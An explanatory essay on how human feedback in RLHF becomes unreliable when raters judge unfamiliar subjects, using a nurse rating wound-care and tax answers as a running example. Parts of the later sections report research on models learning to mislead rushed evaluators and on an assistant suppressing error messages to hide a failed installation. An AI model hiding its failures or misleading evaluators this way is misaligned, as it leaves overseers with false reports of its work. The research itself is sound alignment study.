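# Learning from human feedback that is unreliable in unfamiliar situations

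## What does it mean for feedback to be unreliable in unfamiliar situations?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on human feedback, meaning people's ratings, comparisons or corrections of the system's behaviour. Developers use it for goals they cannot write down as a formula. For example, nobody has an equation for a helpful answer, but most people can look at two answers and pick the more helpful one. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to revealed preference theory, a part of economics that infers what people want from what they choose.

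A person's choices reveal what she wants only if she can tell which option will give it to her. Often she can, but in an unfamiliar situation, one unlike those she has knowledge or experience of, she may have little basis for judging. She still has to choose, and her choice looks the same in the data as an expert's.

Suppose a retired nurse is paid to read questions and pick the better of two answers from an AI assistant. Some questions are about wound care, which she practised for thirty years. Others are about tax law, which she knows mostly from filing her own tax return. When a question is about a heavily weeping leg ulcer, she immediately sees that one answer recommends a thin film dressing, which would trap the fluid against the skin, so she picks the other. When a question is about the tax due on an inherited house, both answers are fluent but they give different figures, and she picks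 the one with the firmer tone. Both picks go into the training data in the same form and with the same weight.

### From a comparison to a trained system

Training on human feedback usually starts with a language model that has already learned from a lot of text and then from examples of good answers written by people. Written examples are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or safety there is often no single correct answer. Developers collect comparisons mainly because comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one.

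A record of one comparison contains the question, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from the PRISM dataset. The question asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, so it is worth checking a recent source. The person comparing them preferred the second answer. Someone who followed the news would choose it because it was right, while someone who did not might choose it because it was longer and sounded careful, and the record would be the same in both cases.

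Developers use many such records to fit a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a piece of behaviour. It is often a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score. Fitting adjusts the model until preferred answers tend to score above rejected ones. Only the differences between scores affect the fit, so adding ten points to every score would not change how well the model fits the comparisons.

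The last step trains the assistant itself. It answers many questions, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model because, as Liu and colleagues explain, the assistant may otherwise exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. In practice, developers repeat the whole cycle, collecting new comparisons of the improved assistant's answers. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, trains the assistant directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but makes the same assumption about how people choose.

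The assistant learns from a prediction of the nurse's approval, mostly on questions she has never seen. Nothing in the process checks whether the ulcer healed or the tax bill was correct.

### The choice model

People shown the same pair twice do not always choose the same way, so fitting a reward model takes some assumption about how choices relate to values. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. With one extra number in it, the formula is:

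P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the values the person choosing places on the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. The rationality parameter, β (beta), measures how closely her choices follow those values. At β = 0, she picks each answer with probability one half, whatever their values. As β grows, she becomes nearly certain to pick the answer she values more.

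If A is better than B by 1 and β = 2, the nurse picks A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. With β = 0.2, the probability is 1/(1 + exp(−0.2)), or about 0.55. She might pick the better option about 88% of the time on wound care and 55% of the time on tax.

These two numbers also determine how much we should learn from each of her picks. Suppose either A or B is better by 1, and we don't know which. If she picks A on wound care, the odds that A is better go up by a factor of about 7.4, which is 0.88 divided by 0.12. On tax, the factor is only about 1.2, so it would take ten tax picks for the same answer to give as much evidence as one pick on wound care.

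*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) presents a derivation of the Bradley–Terry formula in which each answer has a true value to the person. When she chooses, a random disturbance shifts each value up or down, and she picks whichever answer then looks better. If the disturbances are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities match the formula exactly. β is one divided by the scale of the disturbance, so a scale of 0.5 gives β = 2 and a scale of 5 gives β = 0.2. Because both answers' disturbances come from the same distribution, the formula covers only errors that don't systematically favour one kind of answer.

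Ordinary practice leaves β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1 for every person and every case. Liu and colleagues describe this as an assumption that everyone who labels data chooses by the same mechanism. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on differences between raters, notes that the standard method pools all the comparisons and drops the information about who made them. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) criticizes the usual training objective for treating every pair of answers the same, however large or small the difference in quality.

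Suppose the better answer is better by 1 on both subjects, and the nurse picks it 88 times in 100 on wound care and 55 times in 100 on tax. With β fixed at 1 for both subjects, the gap that best fits her choices is 2 on wound care and 0.2 on tax. The reward model ends up with a tenfold difference that does not exist in her values. Her ignorance of tax appears in the scores as near-indifference between a good tax answer and a bad one, so an assistant trained on those scores gains very little by getting tax right.

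Giving each person her own β would be an improvement across people, and several research groups have done so. It would not help much here, since the nurse is one person with two levels of reliability, and a single number for her would land somewhere between them. Liu and colleagues make the same criticism and point to recent work in which β varies with the type of question. (The symbol is a trap for readers of the technical literature. In direct preference optimisation, β stands for the strength of the penalty on drifting from the starting model and has nothing to do with anyone's reliability.)

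### Four ways a judgement goes wrong

So far the nurse's errors on tax have been random, which is the easiest kind to tolerate. Other errors are systematic, and β does not describe them.

Some unreliable feedback comes from random slips, as when people click the wrong button, lose concentration or hurry. Casper and colleagues add that labellers often earn a fixed amount per example, which gives them an incentive to work carelessly. Collecting more data corrects for random slips if they are independent and labellers still favour the better answer, even slightly. For example, if each labeller picks the better tax answer 55 per cent of the time, the majority of 101 labellers is right about 84 per cent of the time, and the majority of 1,001 is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

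**Systematic bias.** Now suppose the nurse likes a confident tone for its own sake. A is still better by 1, but B has the firmer tone, which is worth 1.5 to her, so she responds to a gap of 0.5 in favour of B. With β = 2 she picks A only 27 times in 100. A majority vote among 101 people who share her taste would almost never pick A, and a vote among 1,001 would pick it even less often. Extra comparisons only give a more precise estimate of the wrong gap. A less consistent judge with the same bias would do less damage, because with β = 0.2 she would pick A 47 or 48 times in 100.

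The preference for confidence is a familiar concern in the field. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general introduction, warns that a labeller may reward it even when the answer is wrong. Some methods can correct for a different bias, in which a labeller's choices are systematically backwards. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes models in which each labeller has a trust parameter that can be positive, zero or negative. A negative value marks a labeller whose choices yield good data once reversed. This would not work for the nurse, because she tends to choose the better answer when both are equally firm in tone, and flipping her labels would spoil those comparisons. These models also estimate the trust parameters together with one set of true scores shared by all labellers, so a taste that everyone shares would look like quality. Casper and colleagues note that labellers'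 mistakes can be correlated.

**False or missing information.** A person can want the right thing, weigh it sensibly and still choose badly because she lacks a fact. Suppose one tax answer relies on a relief that the legislature abolished last year. The nurse wants to pay what she owes and no more, and she prefers that answer because she doesn't know about the change and it gives her a lower bill. Others who don't know will agree with her, however many people are asked. In an example described by Casper and colleagues, researchers trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who watched flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because on the screen that looked the same as reaching it. Feedback from more people watching the same screen would not have corrected the error, but one person with a side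 view would have noticed it.

That also distinguishes missing information from bias. The nurse changes her pick once she learns that the relief was abolished, but she may well keep leaning towards the firm answer even after agreeing that tone is no guide to accuracy.

Sometimes a person has no settled preference for a comparison to reveal. Two tax answers may both be correct, one recommending a lawful scheme that saves money but invites an audit, the other an ordinary return that costs more. The nurse has never had to decide how much she would need to save to risk an audit. Her preference is underdefined, meaning that it does not settle this case, and further questioning will not uncover an existing answer. If the wording of the question sways her choice, the average of her answers over many askings measures the mix of wordings.

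Circular preferences are a related problem. Someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, because a different quality decides each comparison. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists such preferences among the known violations of the Bradley–Terry assumptions. No three scores can reproduce them, since A would have to score higher than itself. If the nurse made each of these three choices 88 times in 100, the best-fitting scores for the three answers would be equal, however many comparisons were collected, and the reward model would predict an even split on every pair.

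Casper and colleagues make a related distinction between problems that better practice could address within RLHF and problems that require something beyond it. The first group includes evaluators' careless mistakes and incomplete information. The second includes tasks too hard for people to evaluate even with full information and plenty of time, and people's susceptibility to being misled. How often people err has to be measured, but the distinction already suggests that paying for more labels will help only up to a point.

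Training makes directional errors more harmful than the labels alone would suggest. A bias that the nurse shows only occasionally becomes a regular pattern in the reward model, and the assistant then trains against that reward model for a very long time. If firm wording scores well, the assistant will use it everywhere, including in answers where it has the facts wrong. Random errors don't create a comparable pattern for the assistant to exploit, except by chance where data are thin.

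All four failures are likely to get worse in unfamiliar situations, though probably not equally. A tired nurse makes slips even on questions about wounds, but she falls back on tone, misses the abolished relief and meets trade-offs she has never considered when the questions are about tax. Treating unfamiliarity only as a lower β therefore understates its effect. A lower β means more scatter around the right answer, but a person judging an unfamiliar subject may consistently give answers that are some distance from the right one.

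### Unfamiliar to the person or to the machine

Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the cases a system learned from and those it is given later, which is a common reason for trained systems to fail. The term refers to the system's experience, but the quality of feedback depends on the experience of the person judging. The AI safety writer Wei Dai has proposed that people may undergo distribution shifts too. As the nurse's work shows, a case can be familiar to the system but unfamiliar to the person, or the reverse.

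| | Familiar to the machine | Unfamiliar to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar to the nurse** | Dressing a common leg ulcer | Keeping a dressing dry on a deckhand at sea, which she learned in the harbour town and few people have written about |
| **Unfamiliar to the nurse** | Claiming ordinary expenses for a home office | Applying a tax relief that became law last month |

Her time is best spent on the deckhand's dressing, because she knows the answer and the reward model's scores there are guesswork, with nothing similar in its training data. The leg ulcer is a familiar case, so another comparison would make little difference either way.

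Home-office expenses are a harder case because the feedback can be unreliable even though the topic is familiar to the models. The assistant may have learned from thousands of pages on the subject, and the reward model from many comparisons, all made by people who know no more tax law than the nurse. A check for distribution shift would miss the problem, because the question closely resembles the training data and the errors are in that data. The assistant might even have learned the correct rule from those pages, then lost it when it was trained towards the answers that laypeople liked.

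With last month's relief, neither the nurse's judgement nor the reward model's is reliable. A check on the model would at least flag the case, but the usual response to a flag is to ask a person. Active learning, a family of methods for choosing what to label when labels are limited, often selects the comparisons about which the reward model is least certain. By that rule, the new relief and the deckhand's dressing are equally good questions for the nurse. Liu and colleagues report that some methods choose the labeller along with the question, but that many of these assume a labeller's expertise is the same in every context, which is not true of the nurse.

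An accountant can judge answers about tax, but hardly anyone is qualified to judge some other outputs. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model, and even experts could not follow some of them, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the company withdrew three of them within a day because of a sign error.

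A person may also be able to judge some aspects of an answer but not others. The nurse cannot tell whether a tax answer has the law right, but she can tell whether it is rude, whether it addresses the question and whether a worried reader could follow it. Her feedback on those points is as good as anyone's. A single click for "better" combines those judgments with her guess about the law, so a system that threw out all her tax comparisons would lose her reliable judgments too.

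## How unreliable are human judgements in practice?

The nurse's success rates, 88 per cent on wound care and 55 per cent on tax, are invented. Researchers have tested real labellers by checking whether they recognise their own choices, asking them the same question twice, or comparing their labels with a known answer or another judge's opinion. Labellers often do poorly. But hardly any of these studies varied how much the judge knew about the subject, so they are stronger evidence that human feedback is unreliable than that unfamiliarity is the cause.

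### Choices people don't recognise

In a choice-blindness experiment, a person picks one of two things, and the experimenter secretly swaps it for the other and asks the person to explain the choice. The original 2005 version used faces, and people caught only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried it on the kind of work that RLHF labellers do.

Fifty paid participants recruited through the website Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons that Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant. On half the trials, a second page showed the chosen answer on its own and asked for a written explanation. On four trials per person, that page instead showed the rejected answer under a heading that presented it as the participant's choice. People objected in 18 of the 200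 swapped trials, or 9 per cent, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

One participant chose an answer that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The 91 per cent figure doesn't measure how many labels are wrong, because the participants made their choices before the swap and a real labelling platform doesn't swap anyone's answers. In 69 of the 200 trials, the written reason fitted the answer the person had originally chosen, so they probably remembered it and didn't look closely at the page. Another 71 reasons were too vague to match to either answer ("Good response. I like it"). In the remaining 42, about a fifth of the trials, people defended specific features of an answer they had rejected moments before. These cases are more troubling,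 because those people probably had no firm preference.

In the same experiment, participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 per cent of the time, when coin flips would give 50. This result is less dramatic than the previous one but may matter more. If two labellers each pick the better answer with probability p, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 56 per cent then implies a p of about 0.67, which is closer to the nurse's accuracy on tax than on wounds. The calculation assumes that one answer in every pair is better, which may not be true when both are mediocre.

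Wu calls the material unfamiliar, but only in the sense that participants had never seen these answers before. The study doesn't compare topics they knew with topics they didn't. In earlier experiments that reversed people's stated moral attitudes, participants noticed between a third and a half of the swaps. Settled opinions may therefore make swaps easier to notice, though those experiments differed from this one in many other ways.

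### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also tested how wrong labels affect reward models, using 160,800 comparisons from the same dataset rather than the 50 participants' choices. Wu reversed a random share of these comparisons and trained two small reward models on the result. The usual check on a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. With 10 per cent of the labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by just 0.9 percentage points, and with 30 per cent reversed it fell by 4.5, a drop that a developer could easily overlook.

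The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. It halved when about 16 per cent of the labels were wrong for the smaller model, and about 33 per cent for the larger one.

The Bradley–Terry formula explains why the two measures diverge. Suppose the nurse picks A over B with probability p, and someone reverses a random share s of her labels. A then wins in the data with probability p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s. On wound care p is 0.88, so with 30 per cent of labels reversed, A wins about 65 per cent of the time. A reward model fitted to enough of these labels still ranks A first, and its accuracy barely falls. But the best-fitting gap drops from 2 to about 0.6, so random reversals have roughly the same effect as a lower β.

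To see how this would affect the answers users get, Wu had the damaged reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the chosen answers. The benefit of choosing shrank as the share of reversed labels grew and vanished at 50 per cent, as expected, because labels reversed half the time carry no information. The damaged model's own scores did not reveal this loss, because the highest score in a larger set of candidates goes up even if the scores are meaningless.

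The harm also depends on which labels are wrong. Reversing the 30 per cent of comparisons with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while reversing the 30 per cent with the largest gaps left it largely intact. Wu argues that choice blindness is also most likely when the options are close, which would make real errors more damaging than random ones. The evidence for where choice blindness is most likely comes from a parallel experiment on language models acting as judges, not from the 50 people.

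### Ratings that change from one occasion to the next

Another way to test a judge is to ask the same question again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched for accidental repeats in PRISM, the dataset behind the earlier example about the South African president. They found 44 cases in which one person rated the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, and gave it scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In these cases, the average difference was 35 points. One person read the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

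Some researchers argue that many of the ratings people give as feedback are non-attitudes. The idea goes back to Converse's 1964 work on public opinion. He found that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many of them had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

A constructed preference differs from a non-attitude because the person weighs something real, though they form the judgement on the spot. One annotator scored an AI's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. A neutral answer can look balanced or evasive, and the score may depend on which thought comes first. Preferences like this are underdefined but still carry some information about what the person cares about. Ghafouri and colleagues would discard or downweight non-attitudes because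 they carry no such information.

The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Four more looked like careless reading, and one like a real but unsettled view. These classifications are their own interpretations. One of their tests for a non-attitude was whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about the exchange, so all 18 greetings and pleasantries ended up in that category partly by definition. They also looked only at inconsistent ratings, so we can't infer from the 25 cases how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

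The broader figure for PRISM also has a problem, because it includes pairs with different answers, which a person may reasonably score differently. Among 683 pairs of very similar exchanges rated by the same person, 136 had scores at least 15 points apart, but the answers were identical in only 65 of those 136.

The clearest examples of non-attitudes, where people answer without holding a real opinion, concern greetings, which are very familiar. People may answer at random because they don't know or don't care, and we can't tell which by repeating the question.

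Ghafouri and colleagues found something closer to an effect of unfamiliarity in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. The researchers picked out three pairs of prompts that they judged to make the same request in different words. In 16.7 per cent of 281 comparisons, a person's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. The share was 24.2 per cent for two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls, one of which a person scored 100 and the other 0. It was 5 per cent for two questions about where Goldman Sachs executives had studied.

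It is hard to tell whether this happened because few people know what boron does in a reactor. Both Goldman Sachs questions averaged about 6 out of 100, which left most people little room for a large gap. The reactor prompts also aren't quite equivalent. One involves ignoring alarms and the other suppressing an automatic shutdown, which is arguably worse, although people rated it 15 points lower on average. It would help to have reactor engineers rate the same two prompts.

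Inconsistent annotators were also more lenient. The less consistent half rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. This suggests that the inconsistency isn't just symmetrical noise. It doesn't show that the consistent annotators were right, since someone who gives 100 to every alarming prompt will look perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether filtering annotators this way would produce a better reward model.

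The work itself might also change how a person rates answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that labellers under sustained strain, for instance from distressing material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. Their paper proposes an audit and contains no data from raters.

It does contain a simple model of how such a change would spread. Suppose a share f of labels comes from people under strain, and strain raises their probability of picking the more comforting answer by δ. The overall probability rises by f × δ. With f at 0.20 and δ at 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the reward model learns to score the comforting answer about 0.12 higher. Training can magnify this gap. At the theoretical optimum, it multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength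 of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If λ were 0.1, the odds would more than triple.

Nobody has measured f or δ, and the values here only illustrate the mechanism. As with the nurse's preference for a firm tone, collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove the shift. Pairwise accuracy would not reveal it if the test labels came from the same strained workforce.

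Most of the evidence for strain comes from content moderation, where workers see large amounts of violent and abusive material. There is much less evidence about people who compare AI answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot study, but it would analyse the outputs of three versions of an open model rather than the behaviour of raters. Testing their most direct prediction, that the preference for validation grows with exposure, would require records that are currently proprietary. Strain is also a separate problem from unfamiliarity, since labellers can be exhausted by work on subjects they know well.

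### How often are the labels wrong?

Consistent labels can still be wrong, so researchers need something to check them against. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared the human labels in HH-RLHF with the judgements of a committee of eight highly ranked reward models. In 7 per cent of comparisons, none of the eight models agreed with the human label, and in another 19 per cent only one to three did. Yeh and colleagues take the total, just over 25 per cent, as a sign of serious unreliability.

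A human label that reward models disagree with may still be correct, because the models themselves learn from flawed preference data. If several of them favour long answers, they will disagree with a labeller who rightly picked a short one. The models also disagreed with one another. All eight agreed with the human label in only 37 per cent of comparisons, but that doesn't mean the labels in the other 63 per cent were mistakes. On some questions, such as where to go on holiday, two people can sensibly prefer different answers.

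The original labellers also had to rank one answer above the other even when both were bad, and a reward model has to do the same. Yeh and colleagues had three people judge 160 of the comparisons again, this time with the options "both are good" and "both are bad". The three chose "both are bad" for a significant proportion of the harmlessness comparisons, which is also where the committee and the original labels disagreed most.

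The new judgements suggest that unanimous rejection by the models is a useful warning that a label may be wrong. Yeh and colleagues examined cases in which all eight models and most of the three people rejected the original label. They attributed 64 per cent of these cases to plain mislabelling, but this was a small group already selected for looking wrong, so the figure does not apply to the whole dataset.

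Some of the mistakes are easy to spot. When a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the labeller preferred an answer that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and some toys. The labeller may have made a slip or enjoyed the joke, but probably wasn't ignorant about dogs. The study didn't record what the original labellers knew, so it can't show whether they made more errors on subjects they didn't understand.

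Questions with known answers provide a better test. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used such questions to measure how well people judged a model's output before and after RLHF. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a story was right. They could see the story and the model's argument for its answer. Ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. Participants earned more for correct judgements.

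| Task | Wrong judgements, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 percentage points |

The model's answers barely became more correct, but people approved of them more often. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance.

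The error rates were already high before RLHF, and the time limit is a likely cause. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which most people can't read in three minutes. The people who provided the correct answers had no time limit. So the experiment varied how persuasive the output was for judges under time pressure, but it didn't compare judges who knew the subject with judges who didn't.

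*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on the claim that ordinary RLHF caused the increase. They examined the code and reran one of the three settings, the one with the general reward model. During training, the code had cut each story to roughly a tenth of the average length. In about 87 per cent of cases, by another language model's estimate, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story at all. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to write answers that sounded correct.

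Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text made a large difference. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't check everything either, but the original paper doesn't mention this.

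Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human half of the study. The error rates in the table still measure how often hurried people misjudge well-argued output, but they are weak evidence about RLHF in general. They may be more informative about the nurse's situation on tax, where the reward is also based on the judgements of someone who lacks the facts.

### Experts and non-experts

Testing the nurse alone can't show whether the nurse does worse on tax because the subject is unfamiliar or because the questions are harder. To isolate familiarity, researchers would have to give the same items to judges with different knowledge. The nurse and an accountant could both judge 100 comparisons on wound care and 100 on tax, all with known answers. If the nurse got 88 right on wound care and 55 on tax, and the accountant got the reverse, familiarity would be the natural explanation. If both got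 88 right on wound care and 55 on tax, the tax questions would be harder.

None of the studies described here used that design, and even simple comparisons of experts and non-experts on the same items are hard to find among work from 2025 and 2026. Researchers often take the difference for granted. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a set of reward models, describes prompts for which people outside the field couldn't easily tell which answer was better, but does not measure this. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) left out non-experts, partly because of doubts that crowd workers could label such specialised material satisfactorily. Those doubts may well be justified, but the difference between experts and non-experts still needs to be measured.

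*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared crowd workers' labels with those of the original human coders on 20 texts from each of 14 papers. A panel of language models also labelled the texts, and its labels were closer to the coders' than the crowd's were in 11 of the 14 papers. The coders probably knew the labelling scheme much better than the crowd did, but they may also have had more time or more reason to take care. Agreement with the coders doesn't prove accuracy, because the study deliberately didn't use a correct answer for comparison.

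Experts may not share a single judgement about what makes good emotional support. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts each made 1,050 ratings of conversations, using the same questions and scales as crowd workers. The experts sometimes disagreed, so the researchers didn't treat any one expert's labels as the truth. Instead, they used the level of agreement among the experts as the standard for everyone else.

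How much experts agree can depend on what they are asked to judge. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts rated 60 supportive replies on three qualities. Their agreement was 0.80 for "Soothe" but only 0.40 for "Endorse", on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The margin of error for "Endorse" ran from almost no agreement to 0.64. A developer who hires experts for this kind of work might therefore get dependable labels for one quality and much weaker ones for another.

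Experts can also be wrong about facts in their own field. *DeepFact* (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists in subjects such as control theory and public health, and had AI systems write research reports on questions the specialists proposed. Each specialist had published at least one peer-reviewed paper in the area as first author, and chose the reports they felt most confident about. They then checked claims from those reports, knowing that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. On claims with known answers, they were right only 60.8 per cent of the time. The study had no laypeople for comparison, so we can't tell how much expertise helped. But the results show that familiarity with a subject doesn't guarantee good labels when the claims are complex and time is limited.

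## What must be assumed to tell a mistake from a preference?

When the nurse picks the tax answer with the firmer tone, she may want the law to be right and take firmness as a sign that it is, or she may just like firm answers. The assistant should learn more tax law if she is making a mistake, but it should learn to sound sure of itself if she is expressing a preference. More labels of the same kind won't show which is true, because she would make the same choices either way.

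*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that no amount of observed behaviour is enough to separate what a person wants from how well she pursues it. To tell them apart, an observer has to add assumptions that don't come from the behaviour.

### One set of choices, many sets of values

Armstrong and Mindermann explain a person's behaviour with a reward and a planner. The reward gives each action in each situation a number that measures how much she values it. The planner turns those values into behaviour and contains all her skill, haste, ignorance and bias. A pair fits her if the planner, given that reward, produces exactly what she does.

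They then assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, which is far more than any developer knows. Further data would add nothing, yet very different pairs still fit the person's behavior. Suppose the nurse picks answer A over B on a wound question and C over D on a tax question.

| Explanation | What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | A and C are worth 1, B and D are worth 0 | Takes the option she values most |
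| Anti-rational | A and C are worth −1, B and D are worth 0 | Takes the option she values least |
| No preferences | All four are worth 0 | Picks A and C out of habit |

All three nurses pick A and C. Adding every other question she could face would not change this, since the same method works in each row. Any other reward would also fit her choices if the planner ignored it and just listed them.

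If the system accepted the first row, it would give her more answers like A and C, and if it accepted the second, it would give her more like B and D. It can't be sure to avoid a large shortfall by being cautious either, because whatever it does, some reward that fits her behaviour makes its shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible.

Hardly anyone would believe that the nurse is trying to get bad advice and failing. But that judgement doesn't come from her clicks.

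### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When many explanations fit the same data, scientists usually favour the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, which is a standard way to formalise Occam's razor.

Running the planner on the reward in a fitting pair produces the person's behaviour, so a pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The three explanations in the table come very close to that minimum, because each adds only a line or two to that program. The first, for example, adds only "value whatever she does, and take what you value most".

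The true explanation is probably longer, because it also has to include how far each choice falls short of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of their values has to include how much of each price is an error, which a program that only predicts what people pay can leave out.

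Similarly, the explanation that the nurse likes firm tax answers is shorter than the explanation that she likes correct tax answers, doesn't know tax law, and takes firmness as a sign of knowledge.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is more complex, and they support this with qualitative arguments. Program length depends on the programming language, so they restrict the result to languages that can express simple operations briefly. Even if the conjecture is false, reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a nurse who wants good wound care and chooses well from one who wants bad wound care but is very bad at achieving it.

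People nevertheless judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They illustrate the difficulty with a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter him and expect to lose. If we could see that she was working out the odds from her cards, we would conclude that she wanted the money, but we would still have to know what the steps in her thinking meant.

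### The same ambiguity in β

The choice model from the first section has this problem too. Its prediction depends only on the product of β and the gap in value between two answers, so different combinations of the two can give the same probability.

| β | Gap in value, r(A) − r(B) | Product | Probability of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.88 |
| −2 | −1 | 2 | 0.88 |

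In symbols, (β, r), (2β, r/2) and (−β, −r) fit equally well, however many comparisons the nurse makes.

The change of scale in the second row is harmless when β is the same everywhere, because halving every value doesn't change which answer is best. It matters when β varies by subject. On tax, the nurse picks the better answer 55 per cent of the time, which requires β times the gap in value between the answers to be 0.2. The gap could be 1 and β 0.2, if she cares about tax but can't tell which answer is right, or the gap could be 0.1 and β 2, if she can tell but hardly cares.

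We could separate ignorance from indifference by assuming that a correct answer is worth as much to her on tax as on wounds. The gap is then the same for both subjects, so β must be ten times lower on tax. But this assumption about her values may be false, since after thirty years of dressing ulcers she may care more about ulcers than about tax.

Standard practice deals with the third row by requiring β to be positive, which assumes that people tend to choose what they prefer. Methods that allow some labellers' choices to be systematically reversed need a similar assumption, for instance that most labellers are trustworthy. Without one, reversing every labeller's trust parameter and every score at once would leave all the predictions unchanged.

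### Modelling what the evaluator believes

A choice that looks perverse may make sense once we know what the person thought her options were. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) builds this into its choice model for evaluators who see only part of what happened. The evaluator gives a probability to each course of events that could have produced the evidence she sees, and uses those probabilities to work out the average value. She then compares these averages, rather than the true values, by the usual formula with a positive β.

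Their main example is an AI assistant that installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, software for running calculations on graphics cards. Installing the driver adds 1 to the evaluator's payoff, and a failed CUDA installation subtracts 5. The assistant can also hide a failure by suppressing error messages, which subtracts a further amount, set here at 1. The evaluator sees only a log. Suppose that when the log doesn't mention CUDA, she thinks the assistant is equally likely to have never tried to install it or to have hidden a failure.

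| What the assistant did | True value | What the log shows | Value as it looks to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped after the driver | 1 | Driver installed | −2 |
| Tried CUDA and failed openly | −4 | Driver installed, CUDA error | −4 |
| Tried CUDA and hid the failure | −5 | Driver installed | −2 |

The quiet log looks worth −2 to her because that is the average of 1 and −5. A hidden failure therefore looks better than an open one, although it is worse. If developers treat her comparisons as accurate, they will train the assistant to hide its errors. This incentive disappears only if she puts the chance of a hidden failure above five in six. In simulations, the assistant's behaviour switched where the theory predicted.

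Too much suspicion can also do harm. In a second example, the evaluator doubts that a quiet log means a successful installation, so the assistant learns to produce long logs that she doesn't want to read.

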